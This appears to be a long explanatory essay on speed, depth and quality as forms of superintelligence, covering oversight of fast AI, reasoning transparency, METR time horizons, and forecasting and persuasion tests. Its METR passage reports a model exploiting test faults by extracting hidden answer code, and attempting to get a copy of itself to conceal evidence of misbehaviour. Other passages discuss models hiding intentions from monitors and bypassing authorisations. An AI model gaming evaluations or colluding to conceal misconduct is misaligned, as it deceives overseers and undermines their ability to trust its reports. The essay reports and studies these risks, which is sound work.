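Amdahl's law also weakens an old argument that faster AIs could keep speeding up their own improvement. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that. The time needed to build chip factories would probably limit progress much earlier, because faster design does not shorten construction steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

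### Hutter's sped-up world

Hutter also imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If extra computing power sped up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they would notice no change within their world. Through a window onto ours, they would see people moving more and more slowly, but not getting any dumber.

People watching from outside would see the virtual world speed up. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind as they watched. Eventually the activity would be too fast for their equipment and would look like noise. The society could therefore speed up enormously without either side seeing an increase in intelligence.

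The result is different if the mind speeds up but its surroundings do not. A chess player who secretly had an hour for every one-minute move would seem much stronger to her opponent, although she would feel no cleverer. Hutter points out that such a mind gets more time to think about each event but less new information for each hour of thought. Its decisions should improve, up to a point. How much more intelligent it appears depends largely on whether the test has a deadline, and Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

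Hutter's slow-motion replay of a fast mind would work best if intelligence had a ceiling and people were already near it. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player cannot improve, so extra speed only ends the game sooner, and a spectator could easily follow a slowed recording. Hutter doubts that people are near the ceiling in the real world. A slowed recording would let people understand a mind that was only faster than theirs, but might not be enough if that mind also thought better.

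### The slow executive and the flash crash

In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, Aguirre illustrates the speed gap from the overseer's side by imagining a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of his company. If he takes a week to review a plan, the company waits 50 weeks. While he sleeps for eight hours, his staff live through 400 hours, the equivalent of ten working weeks. According to the newsletter Import AI, the staff would develop well-meaning ways to work around him until the company hardly needed his decisions, so he would lose control without anyone rebelling.

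Aguirre's argument combines the speed difference with limited communication and diverging goals, and speed alone supports a weaker conclusion. Company boards already govern organisations that do far more than any director could follow, by setting budgets, reserving the largest decisions for themselves and relying on auditors. The analogy with an executive also leaves out the operator's ability to stop the AI when he goes home, which an executive can't do with his staff.

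In financial markets, machines have already acted too fast for the people in charge of them to keep up. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. According to US regulators, a large automated sell order led high-speed trading programs to pass the same contracts rapidly back and forth. The fall in stock-index futures ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in that time, so only an automatic pause could have been quick enough.

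These programs were fast but far from superintelligent. Sandberg describes a similar case from 2013, when the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War and oil prices jumped. Traders who stopped to check the message would have been too late, and once prices were moving, it no longer made sense to act on the truth alone.

Sandberg also warns that circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading automatically, stop only events their designers described in advance. In the 2010 crash, for example, the market-wide circuit breakers for stocks never tripped because the fall did not reach their threshold.

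### What it costs to slow a machine down

Genewein and colleagues note that an operator can slow or halt a digital mind for any length of time. If a system thinks 50 times faster than people, slowing it by a factor of 50 means it does only a week's worth of thinking at human speed while a reviewer works for a week.

The hardware cost of doing this could be small. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* finds that running an emulated mind at half speed roughly halves its computing cost, although its memory costs as much as before. By its middle estimate, memory would become the main expense only at about a ten-billionth of human speed. Slowing a language model saves less, because it still occupies expensive chips unless other users can share them.

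The bigger problem is that a slowed system might act too late, forecasting a storm after it has passed or repairing a security flaw after attackers have used it. The operator also gives up the speed that made the system attractive, while competitors may keep theirs. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company that slows its AI alone may lose business to one that does not, so this safeguard would probably need a rule that binds all of them.

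Letting the system think at full speed and making it wait before it acts loses less time than slowing its thinking. A system 50 times faster than people does a year's work in about a week. If it then waits a week for a review, it still works about 25 times faster than people do. But if it needs a week-long review after every 3.4 hours, in which it does one human week of work, it is slightly slower than a person working without review. The review must also be long enough for the reviewers to check the work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, Amdahl's law applies again, and the combined process can be at most ten times faster, unless several reviewers check different parts at once.

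Luuk's simulations suggest that compulsory waiting slows the most capable agents most. In the digital setting, the highly capable agent finished 8.6 times sooner than the ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries required a slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times sooner. The gap narrows because waiting adds the same time to both agents' work. If one agent needs a day and another needs nine, a four-day wait raises their totals to five and thirteen days. However, the simulated agents could not forge or bypass an authorisation, and a real agent might look for ways to do either.

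A pause has to come at a safe moment. Software can leave a proof half-finished for years, but it cannot just stop while it is steering a car on a motorway.

Reading the records later avoids the delay, but creates a backlog. A model that writes 4,500 words a minute produces about 45 million words in a week. Someone reading 400 words a minute would need about 1,900 hours to read them, roughly a working year. Brain implants are unlikely to help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* reports a half-joking suggestion by Zheng and Meister that typing through an advanced implant might be about as fast as making a phone call. Late reading is good enough for a proof or a proposed drug that nobody has used yet. It comes too late to stop a system from releasing a dangerous file, though it can reveal why the system did so.

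Overseers can also use software that reads at machine speed and alerts them to anything suspicious. Sandberg compares this delegation to that of an empire whose capital is too far away to put down a revolt in time and must therefore give local governors the power to act. The capital then depends on the governors' loyalty, just as overseers depend on the software working properly. Overseers can at least test the software at their own pace before using it.

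## Depth: long chains of reasoning

Depth is the length of the chain of reasoning that a system can complete correctly. It differs from speed, because a faster mind finishes a chain sooner but cannot necessarily finish a longer one. It also differs from quality, which makes the steps themselves better. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in order takes 99 additions, all of which must be right, but someone who notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101 only has to multiply 101 by 50. A better idea removes the need for depth here, but many problems have no such shortcut, or nobody has found it yet, so solving them requires working through every step.

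Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence do not include depth, but Aguirre names "depth of thought". Genewein and colleagues use "depth" to mean an amount of sequential computing, so a system could have plenty of it and still make a fatal mistake at step 30. To complete a long chain of reasoning, a system needs enough sequential computing for many steps and enough accuracy to get through them.

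People can complete very long chains of reasoning when they have paper, time and colleagues to check their work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, fills more than 10,000 pages. Bostrom could therefore reply that depth is only speed plus written notes, since a fast mind with a notebook could do the same thing sooner. But that mind will reach the end only if it finds its own mistakes more often than it adds new ones.

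### Problems that cannot be split up

A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy Sudoku independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through them in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate "wide" problems from "deep" ones. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computing in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

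A clear example of a deep problem is predicting the cells of a cellular automaton called Rule 110. It starts with a row of cells, each either on or off. Eight simple rules determine whether each cell will be on or off in the next row, based on the cell and its two neighbours. No known general method can determine whether a particular cell is on in row 1,000 without working through the rows before it, so dividing the work among a million computers would help very little.

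Liu and colleagues make the distinction precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer work at once, so the number of layers is the number of steps that must happen in order. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The logarithm grows very slowly, only doubling when the input grows from a thousand items to a million. Every other problem is inherently serial. More width can sometimes replace layers, but often only if the circuit becomes exponentially wide, which makes it too large to build.

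Nobody has proved that even one of the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some are, as most theorists do. The argument also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method might handle most cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough.

### How writing gives a language model depth

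Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 100 layers runs all 100 in sequence to choose the next token, whether the question is trivial or very hard. It has a great deal of width because it can take in all the earlier text at once, but information only moves up the stack. Liu and colleagues collect proofs that a transformer that answers in a single run can solve only problems for which a constant number of layers is enough, however long the input is.

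Writing out the reasoning gets around this limit. When the software adds a token to the text, the next run starts at the bottom of the stack with that token in its input. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence. The text acts as the notebook, and a result at the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through it.

Tests in which models reason without writing anything down are roughly consistent with this. Under these conditions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow a chain of ten lookups without a mistake, but it solves fewer than a third of a set of Sudoku puzzles.

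But more rounds of computing do not always add depth. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model can solve only constant-depth problems, the whole model has the same limit, even with infinitely many rounds. They also suggest that language models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general methods, and fall back on the rules of thumb when they have too little room to reason.

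### The arithmetic of small errors

A longer chain of reasoning also has more steps that can go wrong. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps, that chance is 37 per cent if p is 99 per cent, and 90 per cent if p is 99.9 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a system can complete with a given success rate s:

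H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The table gives this length for even odds and for an 80 per cent chance of success.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at even odds | Length at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 37 per cent | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9 per cent | 90 per cent | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99 per cent | 99 per cent | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one token at a time, each based on the text so far.) Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of chain that a system can complete. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the chain ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

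The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real errors often are not. A system might do every ordinary step perfectly but fail whenever a task contains one particular kind of step. If half of all tasks contain that step, it succeeds half the time. A system that makes random slips can have the same success rate, but trying again helps only the system with random slips. Software tests by the evaluation group METR show a pattern between these two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all its errors were random slips, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results.

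The formula also assumes that the system never fixes an error. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, it performs like one that is 99.9 per cent accurate, and the length of the chain it has an even chance of completing correctly rises from 69 steps to 693.

Regular checks help even more. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 23,000. If someone checks the work after every ten steps and has the system redo any block that contains an error, the system completes the chain in about 1,100 steps on average, including repeats. With a check after every 100 steps it needs about 2,700, and with a single check at the end it needs about 23 million. These figures assume that the checks catch every error. They also assume that errors vary between attempts, because a system that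 misread the same instruction every time would never get past that block.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can keep doing an easy task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so the model's failures came from carrying out the steps.

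Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, it would have been right on at most about 95.5 per cent of steps. Its accuracy on the first step was much higher than that, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

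To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the earlier turns. When the record was correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not the main problem. When the record contained wrong totals, the same models made more mistakes of their own. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

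Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

The last experiment measured the longest series of additions that each model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540, a difference too small to show up on a short test.

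These models are from 2025, and the task is an imperfect test of depth because numbers can be added in pairs instead of in order, so a model could in principle find a shallow method. A spreadsheet would also have got every total right, and language models can pass such steps to ordinary software, which makes those steps almost perfectly reliable. Sinha and colleagues point out that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to software, and that a model still has to call the right tool each time.

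### METR's time horizons

The number of steps in a real task is usually unknown, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then gives the AI six attempts at each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

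METR leaves out tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task might involve debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of depth than the total amount of work would be.

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months in METR's original analysis, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs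 from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite at that time had few very long tasks, and none that took a person more than 30 hours.

Cheating makes the newer figures even less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is the most sensible measure of depth, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has skipped the chain of steps. But this figure could be too low, because a model that cheats might have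 been able to do the task honestly.

The same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

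The horizon estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) found in a March note that other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The growth in horizons is therefore much better established than the horizon of any particular model.

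Even an exact horizon would only be a proxy for depth. A person can spend an hour on one difficult idea or on two hundred easy steps, and METR would record an hour for both. A model might also fail a long task because it lacks a fact, or pass because it can write a program in one go that a person would build in stages. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

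METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a different benchmark index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Some of the difference probably has little to do with depth, since real projects also depend on unwritten context and on judging what is worth doing.

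A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low for many uses. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take far more tasks, almost none of them faulty. If errors were independent and equally likely at every point in a task, the 99 per cent horizon would be about one sixty-ninth of the 50 per cent horizon, so a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have a 99 per cent horizon of about ten minutes.

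### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A language model gains depth by writing out its reasoning, which leaves a record that people can read. The record is useful for oversight only if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call the reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't, for example when a model uses a hint about the right answer and then writes a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint.

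METR (2025) nevertheless found that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. The structure of the transformer suggests why. A model can make up an explanation for something it worked out in a single pass through its layers, but if a task needs more sequential steps than those layers allow, the model has to write out intermediate results. A plan that takes many steps to work out is therefore harder to hide than a simple bias, though the model could still write the steps in a form that people misread.

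The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some evidence that the record of a model's reasoning is still useful. METR had access to the raw reasoning, and OpenAI shared incidents from its own use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught it, and partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the written reasoning. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to act on them without writing them down. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

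Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved 77 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, while GPT-5.5 solved 39 per cent. Adding a count from 1 to 500 to the question raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points, so extra tokens can help even when their content is irrelevant to the problem, presumably because they give the model more width.

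Developers could also remove the written steps deliberately. In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested one such method on small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). The method came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on school mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, and was much faster. On tasks that required tracking a changing situation, it generalized better to sequences longer than those in its training. If the method works as well in large models, companies will have a commercial reason to give up the readable record of a model's reasoning.

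### Checking a long chain

Even a completely honest record takes a long time to check. At a minute per step, one reviewer would need about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, to check a chain of 10,000 steps. But checking can often be split among many reviewers, even when the answer had to be found one step at a time. If every intermediate result is written down, a hundred reviewers can each check a hundred steps and finish in less than two hours. Computers already do this kind of checking for proofs written in a formal language. Ordinary reasoning is harder to divide up because it contains false starts and leaves out steps, and a reviewer who starts at step 5,000 may not know what the terms mean.

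For overseers who cannot check everything, checking a sample works badly when each step depends on the last. In the search for a drug against the resistant bacterium, the AI might trace a molecule's effects through 300 reactions and get the 40th wrong. The remaining 260 steps could all follow correctly from the false result, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of them. If she checks 30 of the 300 steps at random, she has only a one in ten chance of picking the faulty one.

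She would do better to test the intermediate results against something outside the chain. If by step 50 the reasoning predicts that a certain enzyme stops working, a laboratory can measure the enzyme, and the error at step 40 will probably show up even if nobody has read that step. The team then has to redo ten steps instead of 260. But each test takes time and money, so the team will be under pressure to run fewer, especially once the AI has passed the last twenty tests.

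Software agents raise the same problem when they work for hours between reviews. If an agent misunderstands its instructions in the first ten minutes of a twelve-hour job, it can spend the remaining hours building on the mistake. Its operator can throw away a faulty program and start again, but cannot take back emails the agent has sent or recover deleted files that had no backup.

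## Quality: thinking that more time would not replace

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people could not do no matter how long they tried. If the ten researchers would have thought of the slimy coating around their bacterium in the twelfth year, a machine that thinks of it in the first year may only be faster than they are.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach any human insight in "a thousand years of doggy living". He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in more than speed. Even the weak kind worried him, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards has a year to plan for every 32 seconds of theirs and would probably find a way out. Vinge said he could not describe the strong kind precisely,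 but he expected such minds to communicate much faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

The dog is limited by its brain, but also by having nobody to learn from. A person who spent a thousand years alone, without language or books, might not reach many human insights either. Our species is about 300,000 years old but has had writing for only about 5,000 years. A fairer test would give the dog equally fast companions, patient teachers and a library. Vinge's question has force because most of us would still expect the dog to fail at geometry.

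### From apes to people, and perhaps further

The usual argument for quality superintelligence compares us with apes. Fairly small changes separate an ape's brain from a human one, yet they made humans capable of whole fields of thought, such as physics and law, that are completely beyond apes. Nothing suggests that humans are the last step of this kind. Some possible minds could therefore exceed ours in the way that ours exceed those of apes.

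The changes look small in some ways, since human and chimpanzee brains consist of the same kinds of cells and the two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. But the human brain is also about three times as large, which is not obviously a small change, and nobody knows which of the differences mattered. If it was mainly size, AI developers could try to repeat the step with more chips. If it was a particular change in the wiring, they would have to find the next such change without an example to copy.

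It is also unclear how much of human thought we owe to our brains. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) attribute people's lead over their pre-technological ancestors to tools and accumulated knowledge, not to biology. That explains well why we know more than people did 20,000 years ago, but it does not explain the gap between us and apes. Chimpanzees raised among people have learned some signs and symbols, but none has learned algebra. Biology seems to have given us the ability to build up a culture and learn from it, and most of our progress since then probably came from that culture.

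The claim that humans are not the last step is the hardest to test. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer finds it implausible that we have just reached a peak, given how recently humans appeared. He also suggests that quantum physics is near the limit of what we can comprehend, since after a century we still have no good intuitive grasp of it. This is modest evidence, because physicists calculate with the theory very accurately, and lacking a mental picture of something doesn't mean we can't understand it.

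Some improvements can happen only once. If an engineer lets a calculator that can only add and multiply also store results, choose between instructions and repeat them until some condition holds, it can run any program that fits in its memory. Further instructions make it faster or more convenient but do not let it run any new programs. If humans differ from apes in having general language and abstract thought, we may already have made an improvement of this kind, with no similar one left to make.

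Even if every premise is true, it follows only that such minds are possible. A system that learns mostly from human writing might never become one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of apes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can add both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

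Deutsch then considers a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees that aliens' brains may contain special hardware for comprehending something we cannot, just as we comprehend quantum mechanics and apes cannot. Deutsch replies that any such hardware is still only a computer that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and a person who had it connected to her brain would gain whatever the special hardware provides. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give even an ape a fully human intellect, although he thinks that doing so would be highly immoral.

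The LessWrong forum user alanf, who defends Deutsch, adds that if people learn how to write artificial general intelligences, they will also be able to simulate them. Speed and memory would then put no limit on human understanding. Any limit would have to come from some other factor, and it is hard to say what that could be. Our brains evolved among hunter-gatherers, who had no need for quantum mechanics, yet some of us can do it. We would expect this if people had a general ability to explain things, but it is surprising if they have only a collection of particular skills.

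The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people already differ a great deal. More than a fifth of American adults in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks nearly all of them could learn such things. He blames their culture and interests, and compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised in different families still get similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that the cause could be something in how adults treat the children that no study has controlled for, which is possible, though nobody has identified such a cause.

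The critics mostly accept that people are universal in theory but deny that this matters much in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that all general-purpose computers can in theory run the same programs, yet nobody concludes that they are equally capable. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further, arguing that a finite memory restricts which concepts a mind can hold at all, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in the quality of thinking.

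A person can also run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose a woman works through a language model's calculations by hand, at one per second. A billion of them would take her almost 32 years, and a large model needs more than that to produce a single token, which may be only part of a word. When she finished, she still wouldn't know why the model produced that token. Deutsch could reply that she should add the extra speed and memory to her own mind, as he proposes. But the people who have to oversee AI in the near future will have ordinary brains, so even if Deutsch is right about what people might become, that won't help them much.

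A failure to understand something can never refute Deutsch, because he can always reply that the person needed more time or memory. The practical question is easier to test. We could take a result that an AI has reached and give able people good teachers, full notes and ten years to learn it. If they understood it well enough to solve new problems with the same ideas, the AI had only been faster. If they could confirm every step but never use the ideas themselves, that would be evidence of a difference in quality. If the results of one generation of AI took two years to learn, those of the next took ten, and later ones took longer than a career, people would have reached a practical limit, whatever is possible in theory. The underlying disagreement is about whether every explanation divides into pieces small enough for a human mind, and whether someone who has understood each piece in turn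 has understood the whole.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that better minds may have little room to improve on us. They think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations matter so much that AI can far surpass people. In many others, they argue, some error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and people are already close to the lowest error possible. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, in two test cases: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

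A common way of scoring forecasts illustrates such a limit. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, one who says 60 per cent will score 0.22, and one who says 50 per cent will score 0.25. Greater intelligence could not improve on the average of 0.21, which is only slightly better than the score for saying 60 per cent.

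But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the polls might give a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning, while someone who has noticed a pattern everyone else missed might say 90 per cent. We cannot observe the true limit, so the best available test is whether AI forecasters stop improving once they match the best human forecasters.

### Forecasting in 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

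100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03. On yes-or-no questions, this means they gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots' average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, or about a quarter of one per cent less probability. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

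Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. In July 2026, the scores of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline.

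Part of the benchmark also uses questions from prediction markets, and forecasters are shown the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have ranked near the top, so a forecaster can rank high on these questions without using any judgement.

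Even a real tie would not show that AI forecasters think as well as people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, but he considers AI's judgement generally worse than ours. Its great advantage, he says, is that it can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. If de Neufville is right, AI forecasters are making up for weaker judgement with speed and wide reading.

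The forecasting results so far fit the prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. But the results would look the same if AI were on its way past the human level. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to be statistically significant, and with a score near zero we cannot yet tell whether progress has stopped or only paused. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

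### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

In experiments, AI appears to have become more persuasive than the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, then were randomly assigned to a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a selection tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, across nearly 20,000 conversations, the AIs moved people's views about five points more than the debaters and canvassers did. The AIs also got people to give more real money to charity.

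In a second experiment in the same study, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, which included feedback on how persuasive they had been. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, these debaters did as well as it did. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more in the time available.

Other comparisons have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four AI models changed views on immigration more than a human advocate did. But the advocate appeared in a 30-to-60-second video, long enough for perhaps 80 to 160 words. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words and could respond to what the participant said.

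*AI is not normal technology* regards both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already falsified or about to be. This seems premature for persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not surpass trained people at getting others to act *against their own self-interest*. A participant loses nothing by changing a rating on a policy. Donating money is closer to acting against self-interest, though many donors are glad to have given. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. An AI could be excellent at persuasion without being unusually good at manipulation.

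There is also little sign of superhuman persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to it, we should see it working, and he finds no evidence that it is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Unlike study participants, who have agreed to sit through the conversation, voters at home can end it whenever they like.

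Even if forecasting or persuasion had a ceiling, we could infer little from it about other kinds of work. Chance limits every election forecast, and a listener can always refuse to change her mind, but neither limit applies to a mathematical proof. De Neufville notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. A mind of higher quality would have far more room to outperform others in mathematics than in predicting elections.

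### Strategies that people would not recognise

If AI exceeds people in quality, it could find plans that no human reviewer would think of. Yampolskiy (2019) discusses this in *Unpredictability of AI* as cognitive uncontainability, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot conceive of all the strategies open to it. It is *strongly* uncontainable if it can succeed with strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance.

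A chess program that wins with an unexpected move is uncontainable in the ordinary sense, though a good teacher can often explain the move afterwards. A modern prisoner held by tenth-century guards would be uncontainable in the strong sense. The guards might search the prisoner for ropes and knives, find a small radio, see nothing dangerous about it and hand it back.

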